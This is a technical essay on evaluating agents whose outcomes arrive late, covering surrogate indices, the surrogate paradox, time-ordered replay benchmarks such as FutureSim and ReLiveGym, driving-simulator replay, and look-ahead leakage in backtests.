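A simpler remedy is a waiting window. For example, the evaluator includes only customers whom the agent contacted at least ten days ago, and counts only purchases made within ten days of the message. This gives a purchase rate of 6.3 percent for the old agent and 7.6 percent for the new one, which ranks them correctly. A 30-day window gives 9.5 and 11.4 percent, which are closer to the final rates but arrive 20 days later. *Capturing Delayed Feedback in Conversion Rate Prediction via Elapsed-Time Sampling* describes the same trade-off for advertising systems that update their models continuously, where waiting produces more accurate labels but older data.

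A window can still favour the wrong agent if one agent makes customers decide faster. Suppose a third agent writes urgent messages, and only 9 percent of its customers ever buy, but those who do take five days on average. By day 10 it has sold to 7.8 percent of its customers and appears slightly better than the agent that will reach 12 percent.

Evaluators can also keep the recent customers and reweight their purchases. If F(e) is the share of eventual purchases that normally arrive within e days, each purchase in a group contacted e days ago counts as 1/F(e) purchases. Suppose the new agent contacted 1,000 customers 5 days ago, 1,000 others 10 days ago and 1,000 more 20 days ago. The log contains 47, 76 and 104 purchases from these groups, or 7.6 percent overall. Weights of 2.54, 1.58 and 1.16 raise each group's count to about 120, which gives the correct rate of 12 percent.

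The evaluator can estimate F from the old agent's completed records, without assuming an exponential shape. But this works only if the new agent's customers take as long to decide as the old agent's did. The same weights would raise the urgent agent's 7.8 percent to 12.3 percent, even though its real rate is 9 percent. Recent groups add more noise, because each of their few purchases has a large weight.

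None of this helps with the renewal agent, because its customers all decide on day 90. On day 21 the company has no early renewals from which to project the rest, so it has to measure something else.

### Predicting renewal from behaviour in the first weeks

A surrogate is an early measurement that an evaluator uses to predict the delayed outcome. In 2019, Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang proposed a way to combine several of them, which they called the surrogate index. The evaluator learns from old, complete records how early signals relate to the final outcome, predicts the outcome of each customer in the new agent's short trial, and averages the predictions. In symbols, with Y for the late outcome, S for the early signals and X for what the company knew about the customer beforehand, the index is

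Ỹ = E[Y | S, X],

with the expectation taken over the old records.

Suppose each customer receives one discount or one reminder and is either active or inactive three weeks later. Under the old agent, half the customers were active, and 73 percent of the active customers renewed, compared with 37 percent of the inactive ones, so the overall renewal rate was 55 percent. In a three-week trial of the new agent, 60 percent of customers are active. The index predicts a renewal rate of 0.6 × 73 + 0.4 × 37 = 58.6 percent, which is 3.6 percentage points higher than the old agent's. This prediction is available 69 days before the final outcome.

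*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (Yang, Eckles and colleagues, 2020) gives two assumptions that justify predicting the final outcome from early signals when a company has assigned its offers at random. Surrogacy assumes that the action affects the outcome only through the early signals, so once they are known, the action adds no information about the outcome. Comparability assumes that the relation between signals and outcome in earlier data still holds in the trial.

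Surrogacy can fail in the example. Suppose that discounted customers learn on day 90 that the full price will return, and this lowers their chance of renewing by 15 points whether they are active or not. Active customers then renew at a rate of 80 percent after a reminder and 65 percent after a discount. For inactive customers, the rates are 40 and 25 percent. The old agent gave discounts to a third of its customers, and the new one gives them to two thirds. The index rises because discounts make more people active, but the new agent's real renewal rate is 54 percent, a point below the old agent's. The three-week signals were recorded before customers learned of the price rise, so they could not reflect its effect.

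Comparability can fail even if the action has no such late effect. Yang and colleagues give the example of newspaper articles that only very loyal subscribers used to read. If a new offer leads less loyal subscribers to read them too, estimates based on the old records will overstate how likely these new readers are to keep subscribing. A change in how a company counts a reader would have a similar effect.

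Yang and colleagues warn against checking surrogacy in old data by testing whether the action still predicts the outcome among customers with the same signals. Suppose enthusiasm makes customers both more active and more likely to renew, and the discount has no late effect. Some discounted customers became active only because of the discount, so active customers with a discount are on average less enthusiastic, and renew less often, than active customers without one. The test then wrongly suggests that surrogacy fails.

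However, an agent can choose the better action without estimating each action's value accurately. If the index overestimates every benefit but still identifies the better offer for each customer, the company will make the right choices. Yang and colleagues proved that an agent loses value only where the index ranks two actions in the wrong order.

### Two field tests

Yang and colleagues tested the index on digital subscribers of *The Boston Globe*. In their first experiment, in August 2018, they cut the weekly price from $6.93 to $4.99 for eight weeks for 806 of about 45,000 subscribers. They predicted long-term revenue from six months of payments and reading, and used the predictions to learn a policy for which subscribers should receive a discount. After 18 months, they learned a second policy from the revenue actually received.

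The two policies agreed on 72 percent of subscribers. The researchers estimated that the policy based on predictions earned $8 less per subscriber over 18 months than the other, with a 95 percent interval from $24 less to $5 more. A policy that maximised early revenue alone did not detectably beat giving no discounts. The index also did not beat that baseline when it used only the first month's signals. The eight-week discount was still running at that point, so nobody had yet reacted to the return of the full price.

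This is good evidence for one kind of discount at one newspaper. The paper's larger figure, a gain of $4 to $5 million over three years from two experiments, comes from the index's predictions, and the 18-month comparison can't confirm it.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) ran a broader test at Netflix in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, using 1,098 test versions from 200 experiments with its recommendation algorithms. For each version, they predicted the 63-day average of a measure from its first 14 days. They then compared the launch decision based on this prediction with the one based on the full 63 days. A version qualified for launch if its effect was positive and statistically significant.

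The two methods led to the same decision about 95 percent of the time, but this figure overstates how well the prediction works, because most versions did not qualify for launch under either method. Of the versions that qualified under the 14-day prediction, 79 percent also qualified at 63 days (the precision). Of those that qualified at 63 days, 65 percent also qualified under the prediction (the recall). These figures imply that only about one version in ten qualified at 63 days, so never launching anything would have agreed with the 63-day decisions about 90 percent of the time. However, none of the versions that qualified under the prediction had a significantly negative effect at 63 days.

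With 65 percent recall, a company needs about 53 percent more experiments to find the same number of improvements. Zhang and colleagues argue that shorter tests more than make up for this, because cutting each test from two months to two weeks could allow up to four times as many experiments. The calculation assumes that extra experiments cost little, that they test ideas as good as the earlier ones, and that the gains from different experiments add up.

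The Netflix test was easier than predicting renewals because the early signal was the same measure as the late one, and the 63-day average included the first 14 days. The evaluator had therefore already observed 22 percent of the outcome. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which collects experience from industry, lists cases where this approach may fail. They include new products, radical changes to existing ones, and platforms where raising revenue now reduces engagement. The approach may also fail for infrequent events such as travel bookings, where the company needs other signs of intent. A renewal that happens once, on day 90, is also an infrequent event.

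### Allowing for effects that the signals miss

Saito, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2024), in *Long-term Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*, relax the surrogacy assumption. They divide the expected late outcome q into a part that the early signals explain and a part that still depends on the action:

q(x, a, s) = g(x, s) + h(x, a, s).

Here x is the customer's description, a the action and s the early signals. Surrogacy is the special case in which h is always zero. The estimate from n old records is

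Ĵ = (1/n) Σ [ w(xᵢ, sᵢ)(rᵢ − ĥ(xᵢ, aᵢ, sᵢ)) + ĥ(xᵢ, π) ],

where r is the late outcome, ĥ is a model of the action's remaining effect, and ĥ(x, π) is its average under the new agent. The weight w is how often the new agent produces those signals, divided by how often the old one did.

In the discount example, the new agent makes 60 percent of customers active and the old one 50 percent, so the weight is 1.2 for active customers and 0.8 for inactive ones. Suppose the evaluator has learned from the old records that a discount lowers the renewal rate by 15 points among customers with the same activity. Removing that effect gives renewal rates of 80 percent for active customers and 40 percent for inactive ones. Their weighted average is 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 40, or 64 percent. The new agent gives two thirds of its customers a discount, which lowers the overall renewal rate by 10 points, so the estimate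 is 54 percent, which is correct.

Ordinary propensity weighting could also estimate the 54 percent, but with more random error, because its weights of 2 for discounts and 0.5 for reminders vary far more than 1.2 and 0.8. The advantage of weighting by early signals grows when the agent has thousands of possible actions that lead to similar early signals.

The new estimator is right on average if surrogacy holds, or if the model ĥ correctly predicts the differences between actions for customers with the same signals. It still can't assess a sixth offer that never appears in the old records.

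Saito and colleagues tested the method on a music-streaming service. About four million users received recommendations from one of three policies for three weeks in May 2023, and the researchers predicted listening in the third week from signals in the first. The method's mean squared error was 8 to 13 percent below that of doubly robust estimation, the next best method. (The paper gives 9.2 to 15.0 percent because it divides the difference by the new method's error.) It was 10 to 16 percent below that of a surrogate index. These gains are modest, and the horizon is much shorter than the renewal agent's. The advantage over the index reached 71 percent in synthetic data designed to violate surrogacy.

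### Agents that continue after the trial

A surrogate index suits an action that is over when the trial ends, such as an eight-week discount. But the renewal agent still has most of its decisions to make after a three-week trial. *Predicting Long Term Sequential Policy Value Using Softer Surrogates* (Nam, Nie and colleagues, 2024) shows why this can make prediction impossible. Two policies may lead through the same situations until the last step, where one earns a reward of 100 and the other nothing, so no early signal can distinguish them.

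The researchers therefore add an assumption that they call soft surrogacy. Under this assumption, if two customers have the same history during the trial, the old and new agents achieve the same average result from then on, even if they take different actions. For example, patients who have improved after five days may recover equally well under either of two treatments, provided that treatment continues. Ordinary surrogacy would require the same recovery even if treatment stopped on day 5.

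Under this assumption, the evaluator can predict final results from the trial as with a surrogate index. If the assumption fails, the average prediction estimates the result of a different plan, in which the new agent works for three weeks and the old agent then takes over its customers. If the new agent's main advantage is a better final offer, the prediction would not include that benefit.

The method can handle actions that the old agent never took, because the model uses only the situations that result. A sixth offer is not in itself a problem if it leaves customers in situations that also occur in the old records.

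Nam and colleagues tested their softer surrogates in simulators, where they could run the new policy to the end. In a sepsis simulator, with scores from −1 for death to 1 for discharge, the true value was −0.006 for the new policy and −0.178 for the old one. Estimates made after two of 20 steps had errors of 0.03 to 0.04. In an HIV simulator, the true values were about 405 for the new policy and 337 for the old one, and estimates made after ten of 200 steps had errors of 68 to 72.

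The paper labels these figures mean squared errors, but they look like errors in the original units. The listed error for extending the early HIV rewards is about 404, which is what a forecast near zero would produce. If so, the sepsis predictions were good, but the earliest HIV predictions were no better than assuming the new policy was as good as the old one, which would have been wrong by 68. After 20 steps, the best version's error had fallen to 51.

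In *Short-Long Policy Evaluation with Novel Actions*, Nam and colleagues learned from the histories of many older policies instead of one. One of their tests used data from the first five charging cycles of real batteries to predict whether each would last more than 550 cycles. A model trained on 41 batteries classified 86.7 percent of 83 others correctly. When the researchers trained it only on the 24 batteries that had lasted fewer than 700 cycles, accuracy fell to 26.5 percent, well below the 50 percent expected from random guessing. Those 24 included too few long-lived batteries for the model to learn to identify them.

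A second method stayed at 74.6 percent with either training set. It learned a general curve for how batteries discharge, then used each new battery's first five cycles to adjust a few parameters of that curve. It can predict lifetimes outside the range in the old data, but only if new batteries follow a curve of the same basic shape.

### When a better signal means a worse outcome

An early signal, or surrogate, can correlate with the final outcome across customers and still favour the wrong action. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. Suppose an alarming push notification gets more people to open a shop's app than a plain message does. People who open the app are more likely to buy than people who don't, but the alarm annoys regular buyers, and total sales are lower than with the plain message. An agent that maximises app openings would send everyone the alarming message.

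Lee and colleagues, who work at the online marketplace Thumbtack, built a synthetic example in which they knew the true conversion rates of five messages. The rates were evenly spaced from 10 to 30 percent. The surrogate was the conversion plus random noise and a bonus, which was largest for the message with the lowest conversion rate.

The surrogate and the outcome had a rank correlation of +0.77 across users but −1.0 across the averages of the five messages, which means the surrogate ranked the messages in exactly the reverse order. An agent that maximised the surrogate always sent the worst message and converted 10 percent of users, half the 20 percent that random choice would have achieved. When the researchers reversed the order of the bonuses, the correlation across users was almost the same, at +0.80, but the correlation across messages became +1.0. Evaluators therefore need to compare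 the surrogate with the outcome on the averages for each action as well as on individual users.

Lee and colleagues also produced the paradox in public data about seven types of forest. The agent's action was to name a forest's type, the outcome was whether the agent was right, and the surrogate was a classifier's confidence. The researchers gave rare types more and more weight in training, a common way to handle uneven data. At the strongest setting, the agent's accuracy was 83 percent below that of always naming the most common type, and the correlation across actions was −0.82.

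However, the problem showed up late in the comparison across actions. At the middle setting, the agent was already 27 percent below the fixed choice, while the correlation was still +0.21 across actions and +0.32 across individual cases. A weakly positive correlation therefore doesn't show that a surrogate is safe to maximise, although a clearly negative one is a good reason to reject it.

### Narrow intervals and tied rewards

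The same study shows that a narrow confidence interval can be misleading. Lee and colleagues used about 10,000 logged recommendations from the fashion shop ZOZOTOWN to estimate the click rate of a policy whose true rate was 0.420 percent. A predictive model alone gave a 95 percent interval of 0.438 to 0.474 percent, which excludes the true rate because the interval reflected random error and ignored the model's bias. The standard weighted and doubly robust estimates had intervals that included the true rate, but these were about 0.8 percentage points wide, almost twice the true rate. In a separate synthetic test, the model's error did not shrink as the log grew from 500 to 50,000 events.

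A single batch estimate can fail to show how the frequency of an early reward affects an agent that learns while it runs. The researchers built two rewards that favoured the same messages, but one was available after every event and the other after only 10 percent of events. An agent trained on the whole log found the best policy with either reward, so the batch estimate showed a difference of 0.0 percentage points. When the researchers replayed the log step by step with the matching method, the agent with the more frequent reward was up to 50 points ahead before the other caught up.

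Delay slowed learning as well. When rewards arrived seven days late, the whole learning curve was delayed by seven days. With a 14-day delay, the agent had not settled on a policy by the end of the 60-day test. A batch estimate can't measure this slowdown because every reward is already in the log.

Comparing a personalised agent with random choice can overstate the value of personalisation. In one synthetic test, all users responded alike, so personalisation had no value. The agent still beat random choice by 11.6 percent because it had learned to avoid the weaker messages. Comparing it with the best single message removed the gain.

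### Checking a signal against past experiments

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence from Thumbtack's real system is much weaker than the evidence from these controlled tests. They had only one randomised test of its push messages. A same-day signal was positively correlated with 30-day conversion across users, but the correlation across messages was about −0.8. With five messages, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that negative about one time in 15. The more frequent reward seemed to help the agent learn faster, but the intervals overlapped.

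The company later tested the researchers' chosen reward live and saw no overall business gain. Lee and colleagues attribute this to messages that were too similar in the group responsible for most conversions. They did not randomly assign users to agents trained on the old and new rewards, so the test can't show whether changing the reward helped.

A company with many past experiments can check a surrogate more thoroughly, because each experiment shows whether a change that moved the early signal also moved the late outcome. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how Netflix used 123 past tests to support a new surrogate that combines several early measures. The researchers selected tests that resembled the future ones they wanted to judge. Netflix has since computed the surrogate for 257 tests. *PROXIMA* (2026) proposes a reliability score for existing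 surrogates and a search for customer groups in which they fail.

The renewal company has run only one earlier agent, so it has no such collection. It can compare the average early signal with the average renewal rate for each of its five offers, but that gives only five data points, as few as Thumbtack had.

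## Replaying recorded events in time order

Replaying recorded events in time order needs no live trial, because the events and their outcomes are already on record. An early signal shortens the wait for a late outcome, but the new agent still has to work with real customers for some weeks.

### The clock and the gate

Suppose the subscription company wants an agent that predicts renewals instead of winning them. The evaluator picks 1,000 customers who joined last January and collects everything the company recorded about them, along with the date of each record. A simulated clock, which is simply a date stored by the test program, starts at day 1. The agent can search the records, but every request passes through a gate that returns only those dated on or before the clock's current day. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast-Dojo*, write the part of a collection I that is visible on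 date τ as

I≤τ = {d ∈ I : date(d) ≤ τ}.

When the agent finishes a day, it calls an action that moves the clock forward. New logins and complaints then become visible, and the agent can revise its predictions. On day 90, the gate releases the renewals and the program computes the score. If the agent needs two minutes for each simulated day, the 90 days take three hours.

The gate depends on accurate dates. If an article is dated too early, the agent can read about an event before it happens in the replay. This is one of several ways a replay can leak future information.

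### Three months of news in FutureSim

FutureSim, built by Goel and colleagues and released in May 2026, replays recorded events in time order. The simulation starts on 24 December 2025, and the agent must answer 330 questions whose answers became known between 1 January and 28 March 2026. One question asks who will be sworn in as Nepal's new prime minister. A language model wrote the questions from Al Jazeera reports. The process began with more than 10,000 articles and, after a series of filters, produced the 330 questions.

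The agent can search a collection of 7.36 million news articles from 141 sources. About 7.12 million are available on the first day, and another 244,000 arrive as the clock advances. The agent works in a closed workspace without web access, where it can read files, write notes and run programs.

The environment itself has only two actions, which are to submit or revise a forecast and to end the day. The agent decides which questions to work on and when to revise its forecasts. It must also come up with the possible answers, and can give up to five per question, with a probability for each. Once a question resolves, the agent sees the true answer and its own score, so it can learn from its mistakes during the run.

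### The Brier skill score

FutureSim scores each question with a version of the Brier score, a standard measure of probability forecasts. Let p(o) be the probability given to outcome o, and let y(o) be 1 for the true outcome and 0 for any other. The Brier skill score is

S = 1 − Σ (p(o) − y(o))²,

where the sum covers every outcome the agent named, plus the true one if the agent missed it.

An agent that puts 0.6 on the true outcome and 0.3 on a wrong one scores 1 − (0.16 + 0.09) = 0.75. If it swapped the two probabilities, it would score 1 − (0.49 + 0.36) = 0.15. An agent that makes no forecast scores 0, and one that puts everything on a wrong answer scores −1. In one forecast on the Nepal question, GPT 5.5 gave Balendra Shah, who became prime minister, a probability of 0.34 and spread another 0.43 over four other people. That forecast scores 0.51.

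The best strategy under this score is to report honest beliefs. If the agent's true beliefs are π(o), its expected score is

Σ π(o)² − Σ (p(o) − π(o))².

The first term doesn't depend on the report, and the second is smallest when p equals π. An agent that believes one outcome has a 60 percent chance and another has a 30 percent chance expects 0.45 if it reports those figures, but only 0.27 if it reports 0.9 for the first and 0 for the second.

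Overconfidence can therefore push a score below zero even when many answers are right. For example, an agent that names one answer per question and is right a quarter of the time scores 0.06 on average if it gives each answer a probability of 0.25, zero at 0.5, and −0.19 at 0.75.

### What the agents scored

GPT 5.5 did best. By the end of the period, its most probable answer was correct on 24.8 percent of the questions. DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.1 and Qwen3.6 Plus finished with negative skill scores in their standard software, so they would have scored better by making no forecasts. GPT 5.5 was often overconfident too, having put a probability of at least 0.5 on the wrong answer in 27.4 percent of the questions it got wrong.

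The 25 percent figure is useful for comparing agents, but it is a poor measure of how predictable the news is. Goel and colleagues removed questions that models could confidently answer from evidence available in June 2025, because those were too easy. They also removed questions that models could not answer even with full web access in April 2026, because the recorded answers might be wrong. The remaining 330 questions were hard, and for 229 of them, none of the four best models ranked the correct answer first in its final forecast.

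Two control experiments tested how well GPT 5.5 used the news that arrived during the replay. When the researchers gave it no news after the first day, its accuracy fell from 24.8 to 17.9 percent. When they asked it each question separately, one day before the answer became known, its accuracy rose to 31.2 percent. The agent in the full replay could have read the same articles by then, so it was not making full use of them. However, its skill score barely improved in the separate test, which suggests that it found more correct answers but still assigned probabilities poorly.

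Agents also failed to recover fully from a poor start. In one test, every agent started with Qwen3.6 Plus's weak first forecasts and could revise them for three months. GPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro improved by similar amounts, but no agent got back to a score of zero.

These scores measure a model together with its harness, the software that supplies the model's instructions, tools and memory. In early runs, the DeepSeek and Qwen models made forecasts on the first day and then just ended each remaining day, so the researchers added instructions to keep revising. They also built a harness that shows the agent how much of its working memory is left, keeps notes on each question, and requires the agent to update its notes before a new day begins. With this harness, the models whose scores had started below zero finished above it. To learn how a deployed agent would perform, an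 evaluator should therefore replay events to the whole agent, including its harness.

### Deciding when to look

FutureSim gives its agents a turn every simulated day. But an agent that monitors something for weeks has to decide when to check it, because constant checking uses a lot of resources and a late alert may be worthless. Jin and colleagues built ReLiveGym, released in October 2026, to test how well agents make that decision. It replays news, market prices, company filings and Reddit posts from March 2026 onwards, and its eight tasks last between two weeks and two months.

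Four of the tasks require judgement: warning of sharp moves in a prediction market (where people bet on future events), forecasting the answers to 60 questions, noticing when the news has settled a question, and picking Reddit posts that will attract at least 50 comments. The other four are routine jobs: a daily digest, an hourly price report, a record of company filings, and protective orders for a trading account.

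The researchers compared three ways for an agent to wake up. With the sleep tool, the agent chooses when to resume. With a watcher, it writes a small program that waits for a condition, such as a new headline about interest rates. With a scheduler, the researchers set a minimum timetable, such as every six hours, and the agent can add more wake-up times.

Which of the sleep tool, the scheduler and the watcher worked best depended on the task. GPT-5.6 luna recorded 10 percent of company filings on time with the sleep tool, 61 percent with the scheduler and 76 percent with a watcher. But in the forecasting task, the scheduler tended to do worst. It woke the agents most often, and they kept moving their forecasts closer to certainty, which produced many confident errors.

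ReLiveGym's forecasting task also uses a Brier skill score. It divides the agent's average error by the error of a forecaster who always gives the true overall share of "yes" answers, here 20 percent, and subtracts the result from 1. An agent therefore scores zero if it does as well as that forecaster, whereas in FutureSim it scores zero if it does as well as saying nothing. A forecaster who always says 50 percent scores −0.56 in ReLiveGym.

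### Differences between identical runs

Jin and colleagues ran each combination of model and wake-up method three to six times. They split the variation in scores among the five strongest models on each task into parts due to the model, the wake-up method, the interaction between them, and differences between repeated runs. Differences between repeated runs were the largest part on all eight tasks.

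Some of these differences came from the sleeping interval, which agents in the Reddit task usually picked at the start and kept. A Qwen3.7-plus run with 12-hour intervals scored 5.5 out of 100, while runs with six-hour intervals scored about 38. In one run of another task, Claude Haiku delivered its daily digest for a week, slept for three weeks, and tried to deliver the missing digests on the last day.

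In the Reddit task, repeated runs of the same combination had a standard deviation of 12.3 points. By the earlier rule of thumb for sample sizes, an evaluator would need about 24 runs per agent to detect a 10-point difference between two agents. The spread also matters to a company that deploys one copy of an agent for a month, because it gets the result of a single run, which may be worse than the average.

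Feedback during the run reduced some of this risk. In the Reddit task, an agent can see within a day how popular its chosen posts became. The researchers ran three copies of an agent and, each day, accepted the choices of whichever copy had done best so far. This raised the average score in all six combinations they tested, at about 1.6 times the cost. The method did not consistently help with market alerts. It would not help an agent judged only on renewals either, because the replay should not reveal which copy is ahead until day 90.

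ReLiveGym's clock stops while the agent works, so it doesn't count the time a model takes to respond. In one run, GPT-5.6 terra scheduled itself to wake at 13:40 on 6 March for the US employment report and filed an alert marked 13:40. The price started to move at 13:41, so the alert counted as an advance warning. A live agent would have had about a minute to search the news, decide and file. Jin and colleagues argue that agents that act only occasionally over several weeks don't need simulated response times. That is reasonable for a daily digest, but ignoring response time can give too much credit to an agent that reacts to sudden events.

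### Larger tests and fixed dates

Repeated runs cannot correct for luck in which events happened during the period, because every run replays the same events. Using more questions helps. Epoch AI's *BTF-3* page describes a replay with 1,907 resolved questions, built by FutureSearch, a company that also sells forecasts. Even that many questions may not distinguish the best models. FutureSearch reports that two of them, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, differed by 0.0005 on about 1,900 questions, a statistical tie.

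A fairer comparison also gives every agent the same evidence. In FutureSim, one agent may revise a forecast in January and another in March, so their scores partly reflect when they chose to work. Ye and colleagues instead set between three and ten forecast dates for each event in Forecast-Dojo, and every model forecasts on those dates. They used 230 events from March to May 2026. With search tools, the 12 models had an average Brier error of 0.670 on the early dates, those in the first third of an event's life, and 0.606 on dates in the final third. Without tools it stayed flat. (Lower is better for this measure.)

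All 12 models still did worse than the market prices from the same dates. The best had an error of 0.546, compared with 0.498 for the market. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) found that three agents did slightly better than the market, but it used only 54 questions and a different search system. The two studies therefore do not settle whether agents have caught up with human forecasters.

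### When the agent changes what happens

Every replay of this kind assumes an exogenous world, one that the agent does not affect. The assumption is safe for private forecasts but less safe for published ones, because readers may act on what they read. For example, an alert sent to thousands of traders could move a market price. Goel and colleagues therefore limit FutureSim to predictions that can't significantly change the events being predicted.

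The assumption weakens when an agent trades. On some questions, GPT 5.5's forecasts were ahead of prices on the prediction market Polymarket, and Goel and colleagues suggest that someone could use such forecasts to make large profits. To do so, the agent would have to buy at close to the recorded prices. Suppose sellers offer 500 shares at $10.00, 500 at $10.10 and 1,000 at $10.20. Buying 100 shares costs $1,000 both in reality and in a replay that uses the recorded price of $10.00. Buying 2,000 costs $20,000 in the replay but $20,250 in reality. Other traders may then react to the large purchase, and if they do, the prices recorded for the rest of the day no longer apply.

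With renewals, the assumption fails for the outcome, because the agent's job is to change whether customers renew. A replay could test whether the agent correctly predicts who will leave, but not whether its offers would persuade those customers to stay.

### Driving as a measured case

Researchers in automated driving have measured how much replay can mislead when an agent's actions affect what happens next. They used nuPlan, which combines a dataset of 1,300 hours of real driving with a simulator. nuPlan can test a planner, the program that chooses the car's path, for 15 seconds in three ways. The first replays the whole recording, including the car's own movements, and measures how closely the planner's intended path matches the human driver's. In the second, the planner steers its own car while all other vehicles follow their recorded paths. In the third, the other vehicles also react,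 using simple rules for following the car ahead.

*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) compared planners on 1,118 recorded situations, with all scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Planner | Type | Match with the human's path | Steers; others follow the recording | Steers; others react |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | Learned | 86 | 50 | 54 |
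| GC-PGP | Learned | 83 | 59 | 55 |
| Urban Driver | Learned | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| PlanCNN | Learned | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| IDM | Rules | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| Recorded human drive | – | 100 | 94 | 80 |

The planners that best matched the human driver were among the worst at driving. PDM-Open matched the human most closely, but small errors in its path accumulated once it controlled the car. In one example, it began to extrapolate its own errors after half a second and eventually left the road. In the same situation, IDM matched the human poorly because it took a different lane, but it stayed on the road throughout.

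Improving the match could also make driving worse. When the researchers cut IDM's maximum acceleration to a tenth of its usual value, its match rose from 38 to 48, but its driving score with reactive traffic fell from 77 to 54. The simulator steers by only the first two seconds of a planned path. When the researchers kept PDM-Closed's plan for those two seconds and used a learned model to adjust the rest, the match rose from 42 to 84 and both driving scores stayed the same.

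Whether other vehicles reacted made much less difference. The two driving scores differ by no more than four points for each planner in the table. The larger error came from replaying the car's own movements, because the planner's choices then did not affect what it encountered next. However, the gap between the two scores reached 12 points for the slow-accelerating version of IDM and 14 points for the recorded human drive. The human's path suited the traffic that day, but the replayed car could not adjust when other vehicles behaved differently.

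These numbers come from 15-second tests in a simulator, so they do not show how the planners would perform on real roads. The reactive vehicles are also modeled, with nearly the same rules as the IDM planner, and *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), a later paper on the nuPlan benchmark, warns that this may give IDM an unfair advantage. That paper kept all three tests and also found that learned planners did well when they only had to match the recording but struggled when they drove. Neither extra training data nor training in the simulator closed the gap.

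For the renewal agent, the equivalent of the first test would count how often its offers match those of the company's best adviser. A high score would show that the agent imitates the adviser's choices in situations the adviser faced. It could still mishandle a customer annoyed by its own earlier offers.

### Replay compared with live evaluation

The main benefit of replay is speed. Wang and colleagues note that every cycle of a live forecasting test has to wait for events to resolve. A live version of FutureSim would take three months, longer than most leading models have recently stayed in first place.

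Replay also lets evaluators repeat a test. Ye and colleagues point out that nobody can recreate a past live test for a model released later, because the news and the markets have moved on. In a replay, a new model receives the same articles on the same simulated dates. The evaluator can also change one condition and run the period again, as Goel and colleagues did when they stopped the news at the first day.

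But a replay eventually goes out of date. Once a model's training data include early 2026, the model may already know the answers to FutureSim's questions. A new three-month replay needs three months of events that happened after the model's training data end, so someone has to wait for those events to happen. One wait is enough for every model with older training data, and much of it may pass before a model is released. Jin and colleagues published the programs that assemble ReLiveGym's data so that others can build newer versions.

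The savings in money are smaller. The agent reads and reasons about as much in a replay as it would live, and storing and searching the records adds to the cost. One FutureSim run cost about $50 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and $150 with Qwen3.6 Plus. According to FutureSearch, the newest models at their highest settings cost more than $3 per forecast, or more than $6,000 for one full run of its test. At that price, few evaluators can afford the repeated runs that are needed, given ReLiveGym's results. Jin and colleagues themselves left out stronger models when a cheaper one from the same family already used up $20 in a single run.

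Live evaluation is still more realistic than replay. In a live test, the answers do not exist yet, time passes while the model computes its response, and a large trade changes the price the agent pays. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) describes live tests as realistic but slow, and replays as fast but vulnerable to answers leaking from today's web.

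## How an agent can know the future during a replay

A replay's score means little if the agent could see the outcomes. A look-ahead leak occurs when information from after a decision reaches the agent during a replay. A date gate, which hides records dated after the decision, can't stop every such leak, and it doesn't affect what a language model learned in training.

Suppose the subscription company keeps one row per customer and overwrites it whenever something changes. On day 20 of a replay, the agent looks up a customer who joined in January and reads an adviser's note from April about her refund. The row still has its original creation date, so the gate lets it through.

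### Headlines published after the close

Leaks are easiest to measure in stock trading, where prices record how quickly people react to news. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) presents rta-bench-1, a November 2026 benchmark in which language-model agents trade 56 large US stocks. It replays a rising market in 2026, a long decline in 2022, and the crash and rebound of 2020.

One test used a simple rule instead of an agent. The rule buys a stock for one day after a headline reports better-than-expected results or a raised outlook, and bets against the stock after a disappointing headline. When Wang matched the 2026 headlines to prices by calendar date and traded from one day's close to the next, the rule earned 32.0 basis points (0.32 percent) per trade. When headlines appeared at their publication time and trades filled at the next opening price, it lost 6.7 basis points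 per trade.

The US market normally closes at 16:00, and many companies publish their results just afterwards. Suppose a stock closes at $100.00, good results come out at 16:05, and the stock opens the next day at $104.00 and closes at $103.90. Matching headlines to prices by calendar date puts the headline in the same row as the $100.00 close. The backtest (a replay of a trading strategy on past prices) therefore buys at a price from before the news and gains 3.9 percent. A trader who bought at the next opening would have lost 0.1 percent.

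In the 2026 data, 178 headlines came out after the close. Trades on them earned an average of 103.0 basis points when the headlines were matched by calendar date and lost 8.3 with correct timing. If each of these headlines led to one of the 444 trades in the flawed backtest, the other 266 trades lost an average of about 15.5 basis points, so the late headlines account for more than the whole profit.

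The flawed backtest shows the headline too early and also trades at an old price. Wang separated these two errors by giving two models the evening's headlines before they decided but filling their orders at the next opening. Their returns were 1.4 percentage points lower than with correct timing, with a 95 percent interval from 4.4 lower to 1.9 higher. Early news gave the models no measurable advantage when they had to pay a price that already reflected it.

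rta-bench-1 handles doubtful timestamps so that news may arrive late but not early. For example, an item with a date but no time counts as published at the end of that day. The renewal company needs a similar rule. If its log stores only dates, an agent that makes a prediction at 09:00 can read a complaint that arrived at 17:00.

### Pages that changed after their date

Evaluators often let an agent search the web but restrict the search engine to pages from before a cutoff date. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested these filters on about 390 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. For each question, they collected about 100 pages that supposedly predated it, and a language model rated the amount of later information in each page. With Google, 71 percent of the questions had at least one page with a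 major leak, and 41 percent had a page that gave away the answer. With DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81 and 55 percent.

Some publishers had kept updating their pages. A missile database from 2017 listed launches up to 2023. The text of a 2016 article contained no later information, but its list of related articles mentioned a missile launch in December 2023, which answered the question. Another page was marked as last updated in 2020 but described Finland joining NATO in 2023, so checking its date would not have caught the leak. The absence of an event can also be informative. A timeline of US-Iran conflict ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, which suggested the answer to a question about whether one would start by 2024.

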